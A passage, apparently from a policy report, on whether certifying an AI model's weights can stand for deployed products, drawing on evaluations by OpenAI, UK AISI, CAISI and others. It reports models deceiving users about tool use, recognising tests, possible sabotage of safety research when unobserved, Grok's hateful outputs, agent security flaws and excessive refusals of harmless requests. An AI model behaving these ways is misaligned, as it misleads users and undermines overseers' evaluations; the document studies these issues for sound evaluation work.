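Grouping versions saves a lot of testing. If Heron's developer released a new version every month and outside evaluators had to test each one for the Code's 20 business days, they would spend 240 business days a year on Heron, almost a full working year. Outside evaluators are also in limited supply. The European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that the field was still developing and that evaluators' methods might be inconsistent at first.

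The savings matter more as the number of covered models grows. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. Many would be well behind the frontier, and a full outside evaluation of each would take evaluators away from the most dangerous ones. Strict rules could also delay improvements to filters, much as Common Criteria can discourage security fixes.

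The main objection is that a broad definition of a model can hide its riskiest configuration. Suppose Heron comes in four fine-tuned variants, each available with three sets of tools and with filters on or off, making 24 versions in total. The developer might assess the most advanced variant without filters and the popular chat application, and assume the others are less dangerous. But the greatest biological risk could come from a less advanced variant that the developer fine-tuned for biology, connected to laboratory software and sold to a few dozen customers.

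The Code is meant to prevent this. The risk assessment must cover all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, the least safeguarded and the widely used ones. Under the glossary, "including" introduces a minimum, so the developer cannot stop at those versions. After release, outside evaluators should also get the version that is most capable for the risk in question, which here would be the biology variant. But the developer decides which version that is, and it may not know without testing several. If it wrongly treats Heron as similarly safe for biological risk, it need not give outside evaluators any access.

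The AI Office could notice the omission, because the developer's report must describe the versions on the market and compare their scores where this helps to explain the risks. Customers and researchers would find this harder, because the public summary needs only a high-level description of the results and safeguards. A certifier could reduce the danger with little effort by listing every covered version on the certificate and naming the one tested for each risk. A hospital that bought the biology variant could then see whether anyone had tested it.

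## Certifying the deployed configuration

A hospital that buys a product built on Heron wants to know how it will behave with the hospital's staff and patients. A certificate for the deployed configuration gives the most direct evidence. The test includes the filter and the system prompt, so nobody has to estimate how much the filter reduces harmful answers or whether the system prompt weakens the refusal training.

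### Two products with the same weights

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue for certifying the deployed configuration, using the example of two imaginary products that help doctors make decisions and run on the same weights. When a doctor asks about a drug interaction, the simpler product sends the question straight to the model and returns its first answer. The other has a scaffold that makes the model get the patient's history, current medicines and allergies from the doctor before it recommends anything.

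If s₁ and s₂ are the two scaffolds, then:

f(m, s₁, c) ≠ f(m, s₂, c)

A test that depends only on the weights gives the same result, T(m), for both products, so no calculation from T(m) alone can give the right answer for both. In statistical terms, a product's behaviour is non-identifiable from tests of its model, meaning that those tests cannot determine it.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't establish how large the difference usually is. Let f stand for a single score or rate, and suppose a certifier knows that nothing within the certificate's scope can move it by more than ε from its value in a plain test setup s₀:

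|f(m, s, c) − f(m, s₀, c)| ≤ ε

The plain test would then be enough whenever the result cleared the pass mark by more than ε. Only experiments can show whether ε is 1 point or 30. In their own experiment with 180 transcripts, Vishwarupe and colleagues found a large effect on one model and no detectable effect on another.

The difference can also be small in practice. In an example from the same paper, a patient who takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure medicine, asks GPT-4o whether a potassium supplement is safe. With no special prompt, GPT-4o warns that potassium could build up in the body and advises against starting unless the doctor has confirmed the dose and the need. With a prompt that makes it ask questions first, it asks about the dose, other illnesses and recent blood tests, then advises against starting before a blood test. The second conversation is more thorough, but a patient who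 followed either answer would check with a doctor first.

The same reasoning applies to tests of products. Suppose two hospitals buy the same product, and only one has a pharmacist who checks every recommendation. A laboratory test of the product would give the same result for both, even though its mistakes would be more likely to reach patients in the hospital without the pharmacist. Certifying the deployed configuration removes the uncertainty about S but leaves much of the uncertainty about C.

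### What common benchmarks measure

Vishwarupe and colleagues also examined whether well-known benchmarks measure the properties that matter when people use a product. They listed eight, including whether a model asks about unclear requests, whether users can steer how it works, and whether it helps them check its answers. Two trained coders from outside the team scored 11 benchmarks on each property, from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured), and later scored five more. The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores.

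None of the 16 benchmarks measured whether a model helps users check its answers, for instance by stating its assumptions or how sure it is. Only τ-bench, a test of agents that use tools under a set of policies, received any credit for users' control over the process, with a score of 1. A benchmark could use realistic prompts and still measure few of the properties. Chatbot Arena, which collects conversations from the public, received partial credit for four properties, but Arena-Hard, built from a filtered set of Chatbot Arena's prompts, received credit for only one.

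These gaps are a separate problem from non-identifiability. A benchmark could measure how well a model helps users check its answers while still running the model in the plainest possible setup. It would cover the missing property, but a certifier still couldn't use it to distinguish two products with the same weights. The audit's list of properties came largely from research on how people work with computers, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a list from another field would have produced a different audit. The coders worked from published papers and documentation, so the audit does not cover the private tests that companies run on their own products.

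### Alignment profiles

Instead of a single alignment score, Vishwarupe and colleagues want researchers to publish an "alignment profile", which sets out the evidence and the configurations it supports. Its first entry is the level of the claim. A claim can concern the model's training, its single responses to fixed inputs, its longer interactions with users, or its deployment within an organisation's rules and oversight. A profile for Heron's chat application, with invented entries, might look like this:

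| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Level of the claim | Interaction |
| Evidence about the model | Training method and benchmark scores for the March weights |
| Evidence about interaction | Asks about unclear requests: 1.4 out of 2; helps users check answers: not measured |
| Scaffolding | System prompt of 3 March, web search and filter on, all held fixed |
| Context of use | Simulated adults with questions about medicines; no doctor reviews the answers |
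| Scope of the claim | The March weights with these settings, for this kind of user and question |

"Not measured" is an acceptable entry because it shows readers the limits of the evidence. For example, a hospital that wanted patients to check Heron's answers against other sources would see from this entry that nobody had tested whether the application helps them do so.

Vishwarupe and colleagues say the profile is not a certification scheme, and it has no pass mark. A certifier could still use the last row as the scope of a certificate and add a requirement for each property. The first row would also expose a common mistake. A company that claimed safe deployment based on single responses would have to list both the claim and its basis in the same document.

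One of their rules for reading a profile is doubtful. They write that evidence at one level gives only an upper bound for claims at a higher level, but in their clinical example, the product that asks questions handles incomplete requests better than the plain model does. A test of the plain model would underestimate that product, so its result can't be an upper bound.

### Faults outside the weights

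Few developers publish safety tests of their products as a whole. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used AI agents as of the end of 2025 and found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four, although nearly all 30 relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The index uses only public information and a few corrections from companies, so developers may have run other tests privately.

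Testing a model alone can miss weaknesses in the product built around it. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and visit websites for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), CAISI found that a skilled attacker could get past the product's protections by combining ordinary software flaws with a weakness specific to AI agents. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of receiving the report.

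Testers who had only the weights might have found the AI weakness, but they could not have found the software flaws. A security review that ignored the model could have missed how the weakness made those flaws more serious. Testers had to examine the model and the software together to learn how much harm an attacker could do.

The published details come from OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting the work as a success. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI looked for security problems in both companies' systems, but refers readers to the companies' posts for details of the improvements.

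AISI also tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and its end-to-end tests found faults in how OpenAI had configured the product. OpenAI corrected problems in the product's engineering, its policy enforcement and its classifier training. If a comparable fault in the chat application let messages reach Heron without passing through the filter, retraining Heron's weights would not fix it.

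AISI tested more than the version customers receive. OpenAI gave it prototypes, versions of the models with some safeguards removed, and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This helped AISI find faults faster, including some that real attackers would have struggled to find. A certifier can search for faults the same way, but should measure how well the safeguards work with every safeguard switched back on, including the bans.

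### Simulating deployment before release

A product test also needs realistic requests. Testers who write difficult questions about weapons can learn how Heron responds to them, but not how often it will misbehave among millions of ordinary conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method for estimating that rate before release.

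OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and removes identifying information about the users. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders (other AI models with fixed instructions) count the known kinds. After release, OpenAI applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compares the rates of misbehaviour with those found before release.

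Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or deceiving users about the use of a tool. They usually compared the simulation with a set of "challenging prompts", messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Where both methods applied and the real rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six errors concerned extremist content, where neither the old nor the new model gave an unsafe answer, so the method could not predict a direction. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

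OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its predicted rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 7 or 15. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If the limit had been 10 per 100,000, a certifier relying on this prediction would have passed the model, and its real rate would have been more than three times the limit.

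A much simpler forecast, that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did about as well overall. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it came closer in 8. A certifier most needs to catch these categories, but nobody knows before release which they will be. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also not made entirely in advance, because the team revised its method after the release, though before looking at the results. It later corrected errors in the data for both comparison methods.

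The errors are evidence for testing the real configuration. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so the model and the mix of requests matched real use. The rates still differed from those in the real product, and this mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they ran the model through different software from the software that serves customers. Without the mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

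They also found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt or in what people asked may explain some of this variation. A certifier who looked only at the model's name would have missed it.

OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI therefore treats the simulation as an addition to adversarial tests. Old conversations are also a poor guide to a product with new tools, because users will ask it for different things.

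Outside certifiers also lack access to the conversations, which only the developer has. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, but the predictions were still right about which of two models was better 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An independent body could use WildChat for a rough check on a developer's figures, at least for chat products.

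Agents are harder to simulate because their tools can change files or contact other computers. In a separate study of about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the team had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, earlier tool responses and read-only network services, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to chance. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6 per cent.

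### Test settings that resemble real use

Volkswagen's cars behaved differently when their software detected an emissions test, and a model that detects a safety test might do the same. OpenAI's simulation reduces this danger by using real conversations. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from traditional tests.

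Real conversations are of little use for studying situations that have rarely occurred. AISI wanted to know whether a model used as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI built a realistic setting to test this. The team inspected the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic, and copied Claude Code's tools and its way of managing long conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then simulated the user and the tools' responses.

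To check how realistic the simulation was, the team summarised tasks that AISI's staff had done with the real Claude Code and had models repeat them in the simulation. It then showed each model a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which came from a test. The models, all from Anthropic, scored either slightly above chance or below it. The most accurate, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time.

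The models still recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests far more often, mainly because the tasks were unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish awareness caused by an unrealistic environment from awareness caused by the task. More convincing tools and users can reduce the first kind but may not reduce the second. Souly and colleagues argue that the second kind need not distort a result if the same work would make the model equally suspicious in real use. This argument is reasonable for a company that gives its models such work, but harder to apply to a product whose users never ask for anything similar.

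Even in the improved setting, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7 per cent of cases without reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5 and 36.3 per cent. The team found no confirmed sabotage by either model, or by Claude Opus 4.1 or GPT-5, but acknowledges that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught. The setting also imitates a version of Claude Code that AISI imagined Anthropic using internally. A certifier could treat the result as evidence about a model in a realistic scaffold, but the evaluation did not test the product that customers buy.

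### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems. Under the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface, and a system is high-risk mainly because of its intended purpose. If one company uses Heron to write birthday invitations and another uses it to rank job applicants, only the second has a high-risk system, even though the weights may be identical. Testing the weights therefore could not show which company needs the stricter assessment.

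Many of the required protections also exist only in the finished system. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company that provides the recruitment system must manage the risks of that use, test the system against measures suited to its purpose, and enable people to oversee it. A recruiter's ability to see why the system ranked an applicant low, and to overrule the ranking, is a safeguard that Heron's developer cannot build into the weights. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so assessing the finished system does not guarantee an independent test.

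### Products the developer does not control

Heron's developer can certify its own chat application, but not a thousand products customers build through the programming interface. It may not know what prompts or tools those products use, and it can't promise that a tested configuration will stay in place. It would be unfair to blame the developer when a customer removes a filter.

The company that assembles the product could be responsible for the certificate, as it is for high-risk systems under the AI Act and for laptops that contain an approved radio under FCC rules. That company chooses the system prompt and tools, and can test them together. But it may be a small firm with no access to Heron's weights, its private reasoning, or a version without refusal training. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give such companies information about a model's abilities and limits,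 which helps but does not replace access.

OpenAI's simulation does not fill this gap yet. The main study left out ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and everything customers run through the API. A customer could replay its own conversation logs with a new version of Heron if its users had agreed, but a small sample would support only a modest claim. If none of n replies is harmful, the 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate of harmful replies is roughly 3/n. With 10,000 clean replies, the customer could rule out a rate above about 3 in 10,000. That limit may be low enough for rude answers but not for fatal medical advice.

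Companies might also object that they already monitor their products after release. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that clicks, return visits and completed tasks show whether a product meets the company's goals, but may not show whether users can check what it tells them. A certifier could accept usage data as evidence if the company measured the certified property directly, as OpenAI does when it applies the same graders before and after release.

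### Users who change the setup

A result for the product as shipped applies to its default settings, just as ENERGY STAR's estimate for a laptop assumes that the owner leaves sleep mode on. Users of Heron's chat application might add standing instructions or connect it to their email. The email connection matters more because strangers' messages could then reach the model, which might be able to reply.

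A certifier can deal with some of these changes by treating the settings menu as part of the product. The certificate could cover the defaults and a short list of permitted changes. The certifier could test the riskiest of these changes, but there are soon too many combinations to test them all. The product could also warn users when they choose a setting the certificate doesn't cover.

Attackers who use the hosted chat application cannot remove its filter or alter the weights, so testing the application under attack can still give a certifier some evidence of what they might achieve. For attackers who use the plain API or a stolen copy of Heron, the certifier instead needs an estimate of the model's maximum capability.

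## How far scaffolds, prompts and safeguards change safety results

A change to the software around Heron can alter its safety score by changing how Heron answers users, or by changing what the test measures while Heron behaves much as before. For example, a new system prompt might make the chat application insult people, which would leave its users worse off. Changes in behaviour like this are a reason to test configurations separately. A new scaffold might instead make Heron write "the second one" where the scoring program expects "(B)". The score would then fall without anyone being harmed, which is a reason to repair the test.

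### Grok's instructions in July 2025

In July 2025, a change outside the model's weights altered the behaviour of Grok, an xAI chatbot that replies to people who tag it in posts on the social network X. On 8 July it posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, sometimes without any prompting, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said an update late on 7 July had added outdated instructions to Grok (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off.

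xAI experimented with the instructions and blamed three lines. They told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. None of them asked for antisemitism. According to xAI, they led Grok to go along with hateful posts in a thread when it should have answered responsibly or declined.

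xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in BOOM's *Grok pulled offline then reappears*. An unofficial copy of the full statement, *groks instructies*, adds that no other service using xAI's models was affected. If so, the incident is close to a controlled comparison of the same weights with and without the extra lines. But xAI had an interest in blaming a few lines of text and gave no figures from its experiments. The lines also worked only through the weights, and a model with stronger training against hate speech might have followed them without praising Hitler.

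Testing the whole product does not guarantee that a developer will catch such a fault. In the same statement, xAI says it tests a new model alone and then again with Grok's system prompt and tools, using a range of X personas. It does not say whether the 7 July update went through these tests. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, US lawmakers asked xAI whether it had followed its usual process for updates on 14 May and 4 July. When Grok engaged in Holocaust denial after the May update, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised that nobody would be able to change the prompts without review.

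xAI dealt with another problem that month in its new model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked what it thought, it looked up the views of xAI or its owner, Elon Musk. xAI changed the prompts, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025), but also said that it was working on a fix to the model, as reported in The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The behaviour depended on both the model's tendency to look for its owner's opinions and a tool for finding them. A test without web search would have missed it.

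### Six models in four setups

The Grok incident shows that a few lines can matter a great deal, but not how often they do. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested the same six models on largely the same questions in four setups. The models were the February 2026 versions of Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

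With direct access, the model simply answered the question. The ReAct scaffold gave it up to five rounds and access to a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the question itself. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviewed the first answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first copy could then revise it once. In map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered each part in a separate "worker" call, and combined the answers in a final "reducer" call.

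The questions came from four sets:

- BBQ has 800 questions about short passages that test for social bias. In half of them the passage does not contain the answer, and the model should say so.
- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that test whether a model gives the true answer or repeats a common misconception.
- XSTest and OR-Bench together supply 375 harmless requests, which the model should answer, and 125 harmful ones, which it should refuse.
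- The sycophancy set has 500 opinion questions in which the user's own views are plain. The model passes if it does not simply pick the answer the user would like.

Gringras pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data, and added the sycophancy set in a later addendum. After exclusions, 60,112 scored responses remained. The largest exclusion was 2,000 sycophancy responses labelled as Gemini 3 Pro that had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, an error that would have led a certifier who trusted the label to certify the wrong model.

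On average, 75.9 per cent of responses counted as safe with direct access, 75.1 per cent with ReAct, 75.0 per cent with the critic and 68.6 per cent with map-reduce. ReAct and the critic therefore stayed within 2 percentage points of direct access, the margin that Gringras had chosen in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe response for every 14 questions. The averages conceal large differences between models:

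| Model | Direct access | Change with ReAct | Change with critic | Change with map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy data) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

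They also hide differences between the question sets. Map-reduce lowered the TruthfulQA score from 83.5 to 64.2 per cent but raised the score on harmless and harmful requests by 8.4 points.

### Missing answer options

Much of the map-reduce loss may come from how the scaffold handled multiple-choice questions. BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy set all give the model a list of answers to choose from. When Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs, 75 of the questions had recognisable answer options. After the model had split the questions, option markers appeared in none of the inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. The workers therefore answered open-ended questions, and the reducer, which did receive the options, had to use their answers to choose one.

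To test whether missing answer options caused the loss, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt for 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions. Opus had answered 189 safely with direct access and 157 with map-reduce. With the options restored, it answered 186 safely. DeepSeek recovered about two thirds of its loss and GPT-5.2 two fifths, but Llama 4 recovered nothing. The new prompt also told the workers to consider the options, so that instruction may account for part of the recovery. Missing options probably explain most of the loss for some models and little or none for others.

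Few people send a chatbot a list of lettered answers, so the lower TruthfulQA score does not mean that customers of a map-reduce product would hear more falsehoods. But the same fault could lead the product to give dangerous advice, for example if a patient listed her allergies and the model call that chose a medicine never received the list. A certifier should therefore check what information reaches each call, whatever the score.

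Scaffolds that share the name "map-reduce" can also affect scores differently. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 28 points in Gringras's scaffold but only 4 in a map-reduce chain built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, in which the workers also received the original question. The sample is small, but the 24-point gap amounts to 12 questions.

### Multiple choice and open-ended questions

Gringras then measured the effect of question format more directly, by giving five of the models 220 questions in both forms. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, served as a comparison:

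| Question set | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Changing only the question format moved scores by about 5 to 20 points and could also change which model came first. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model on multiple-choice questions, with 57.1 per cent against 42.1 for Opus, but Opus led by 75.0 to 60.0 on open-ended questions.

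A program read the multiple-choice answers, while another AI model judged the open-ended ones, so some of the difference may come from a lenient judge. The MMLU result shows that the judge did not favour open-ended answers on every question set. But its criteria differed between sets, so it may have been lenient on some and strict on others. Having people rescore the answers blind would be a better check.

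Smaller scoring details also mattered. With map-reduce, 5.7 per cent of Opus's multiple-choice responses contained no answer the program could read, and these counted as unsafe. Excluding them reduces Opus's loss on the multiple-choice sets from 14.7 to 10.7 points. An unreadable answer is not evidence of bias or sycophancy, though a customer might reasonably call it a fault.

### Opposite effects on sycophancy

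On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's score from 49.0 to 32.2 per cent and raised Llama 4's from 11.0 to 29.8 per cent. These changes of 16.8 and 18.8 points are far too large to be due to chance, since the standard error of such a difference is roughly 3 points with about 500 questions in each setup. Yet Gringras found that scaffold type accounted for only 0.5 per cent of the variance in outcomes, compared with 15.1 per cent for the choice of benchmark.

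These findings are compatible because a variance share of this kind depends on averages. Opus and Llama 4 averaged 30.0 per cent with direct access and 31.0 per cent with map-reduce. From the average alone, the scaffold seems to make almost no difference, because the two models' changes nearly cancel.

The setup's share of the variance would be small even without any cancelling. Each response scores either 1 or 0, so with an overall safe rate p of about 0.737, the variance is p(1 − p) = 0.737 × 0.263 ≈ 0.194. The averages for the four setups (0.759, 0.751, 0.750 and 0.686) have a variance of about 0.0009, which is about 0.4 per cent of that total and close to the published figure. A 7-point loss in one setup out of four is a tiny share of the variance, although it could easily decide whether a product passes. The share for benchmarks is larger mainly because some are much harder than others.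 Models pass about a third of the sycophancy questions and nine tenths of BBQ.

Missing options probably don't explain Opus's fall, since Opus was much less sycophantic when it answered open-ended questions. Unreadable answers may explain some of it. Gringras also looked at how often the models' sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus's did so for half of the questions, and it passed 18.7 per cent of those, compared with 46.0 per cent of the rest. Llama 4's did so for a quarter, and it passed 12.4 per cent of those, compared with 35.8 per cent of the rest. Opus may have become more sycophantic because it carried more of the user's views into its sub-questions. But Gringras had not planned this analysis, and the questions that led to such mentions may have been harder anyway.

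A certifier with a pass mark of 40 per cent would pass Opus with direct access and fail it with map-reduce. An average over several benchmarks would be no safer a basis for certification. Gringras estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.879, which is too wide to show whether the score is useless or very reliable.

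### Limits of the experiment

Gringras is the paper's only author and built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Small decisions about how to word prompts and read answers could have favoured Opus. Without Opus's results, the map-reduce loss falls from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and the small effects of ReAct and the critic are no longer statistically significant. Leaving out Opus's results does not remove any influence it had on the software, so Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the study with software built using a different model.

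Some of the figures have also changed. An earlier write-up, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gave a multiple-choice score of 83.0 per cent on BBQ, which made the format gap 16.2 points rather than the current 4.8. It also concluded that the scaffold effect was a format effect, whereas the more cautious October 2026 revision says that the comparisons cannot separate format from reasoning. Further corrections are likely, but a modest one would not eliminate the large losses under map-reduce.

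The benchmarks measure bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and excessive refusal. Gringras calls these proxies and did not test whether scaffolds change how likely a model is to deceive or to help with weapons. The scaffolds were also simpler than commercial products. Other work points to larger effects from scaffolds in general. Gringras cites a study by Yin and colleagues of 750 tasks for embodied agents, such as robots, in which the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model.

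### Critics and instructions to be careful

The critic is the closest thing to a safeguard in the experiment, because its job is to catch unsafe answers. It raised the sycophancy score by 2.1 points and the TruthfulQA score by 4.1. On BBQ, accuracy fell from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent when the passage contained the answer, and rose from 96.8 to 98.6 per cent when it did not. With equal numbers of each type of question, that is an overall loss of more than 7 points, which the gains on the other tests nearly cancel in the average.

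A separate experiment by Gringras suggests that the wording of the critic's instructions is responsible. The six models answered 300 BBQ and 300 TruthfulQA questions directly and through three chains. Every chain made four calls to the model, and only the instructions differed, from a neutral request to an aggressive demand to look for bias (on BBQ) or misconceptions (on TruthfulQA). The neutral version changed no model's BBQ score by as much as 4 points, so the extra calls were not the cause. The aggressive version had these effects, compared with a direct answer:

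| Model | BBQ, told to look for bias | TruthfulQA, told to look for misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.3 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −4.0 | +4.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −4.3 | +18.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −12.3 | +12.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.0 | +3.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −22.0 | +6.3 |

These are real changes in behaviour, since the questions and options stayed the same. Most of the loss came from questions with a clear answer in the passage, on which the models had become too cautious. They answered that they could not tell in 31.6 per cent of those cases, up from 9.4 per cent. The heading "makes bias worse" in the earlier write-up is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the instructions made the models more prejudiced. A hospital would want to know that its product answers "unknown" when the answer is in the patient's notes, but a certificate should report that fault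 separately from prejudice.

None of these setups included a commercial filter or a classifier that blocks requests, so the experiments do not show how much harmful output such safeguards stop.

### One system prompt, three models

Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested instructions and had people judge the results. They call their four conditions scaffolds, but only the system prompt changed. One prompt was plain, and the other three told the model either to ask about anything unclear, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to help the user check the answer by stating its confidence and assumptions.

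Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout each answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under all four prompts, producing 180 transcripts. Twelve of the questions left out important information. Two trained raters, who did not know which prompt the model had received, scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on several properties. Where they disagreed, the lower score counted.

On the 12 incomplete questions, the prompt about checking answers raised Claude's average score for helping users check them from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o scored 0.33 with every prompt. Llama scored highest with the plain prompt, at 1.25, and 0.50 with the prompt about checking answers, although chance could explain the differences between its four scores. A certifier therefore cannot test a prompt on Claude and assume that it works on GPT-4o.

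This experiment has fewer measurement problems than the benchmark scores. The raters applied the same rules to text that a user would read, without knowing the condition. However, with only 12 conversations per prompt, the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect. In the paper's lisinopril example, which was not part of the experiment, GPT-4o with the checking prompt does state its confidence, its assumptions and how to verify its advice. GPT-4o can evidently do this at times, so the result does not rule out a prompt that would work on it.

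### Refusals in chat and with tools

Map-reduce also changed how often models refused requests, and missing options cannot explain this, because the requests in XSTest and OR-Bench have no options. Gringras found that with map-reduce, GPT-5.2 refused 37.1 per cent of harmless requests instead of 57.1, an improvement. But Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful requests, 83.2 per cent instead of 94.4, possibly because a harmful request can look innocent once a model has split it into parts.

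The combined score can hide this danger because the set contains three harmless requests for every harmful one. A product that refuses fewer requests of both kinds can score higher even though it helps with more harmful ones. A certifier should report the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests separately.

The method of counting refusals also affects the results. Gringras first used a program that looked for typical phrases, and later an AI judge. The program measured a 14.2-point softening of DeepSeek's boundaries, while the judge measured a 3.6-point change in the other direction. The program tended to mistake long explanations for partial compliance, and agents often explain themselves at length. Four of five exploratory findings would have been wrong or exaggerated if Gringras had relied on the program.

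These results provide little evidence about agents with powerful tools. Gringras's ReAct scaffold gave the models no tools that could do harm, and the models used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs. The near-zero average effect of ReAct is therefore no evidence that Heron will refuse as reliably with a shell as it does in chat.

Gringras cites Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found leading models unexpectedly willing to carry out openly malicious tasks as agents, and Zhang and colleagues, who tested 16 models as agents, none of which scored above 60 per cent for safety. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that safety training did not prevent misaligned behaviour when models moved from chat to work as agents. However, low scores on an agent test do not by themselves show that tools weaken refusals, because the tasks may be harder than those in chat tests.

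A certifier could isolate the effect of tools by sending Heron the same harmful requests in the chat application and in the coding agent, with the filter on in both or off in both. It should count refusals separately from completed harm, because an agent may agree to attack a server and fail only for lack of skill, and a more capable version of the same model might succeed.

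## Whether one tested configuration can stand for others

ENERGY STAR can certify a server family from a few tests. This works because the certifier has a complete list of the permitted differences between servers in the family, knows whether each one raises or lowers the result, and can assume that they do not interact strongly. The manufacturer also controls what ships. AI products meet these conditions only partly.

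A developer can list the settings of its own products, so if Heron's chat application comes with five system prompts and four sets of tools, a certifier can record them all. Nobody can list every setting for the API, where customers write any prompt they like and decide what to release. A family certificate is therefore more realistic for the developer's own products than for everything customers build on Heron.

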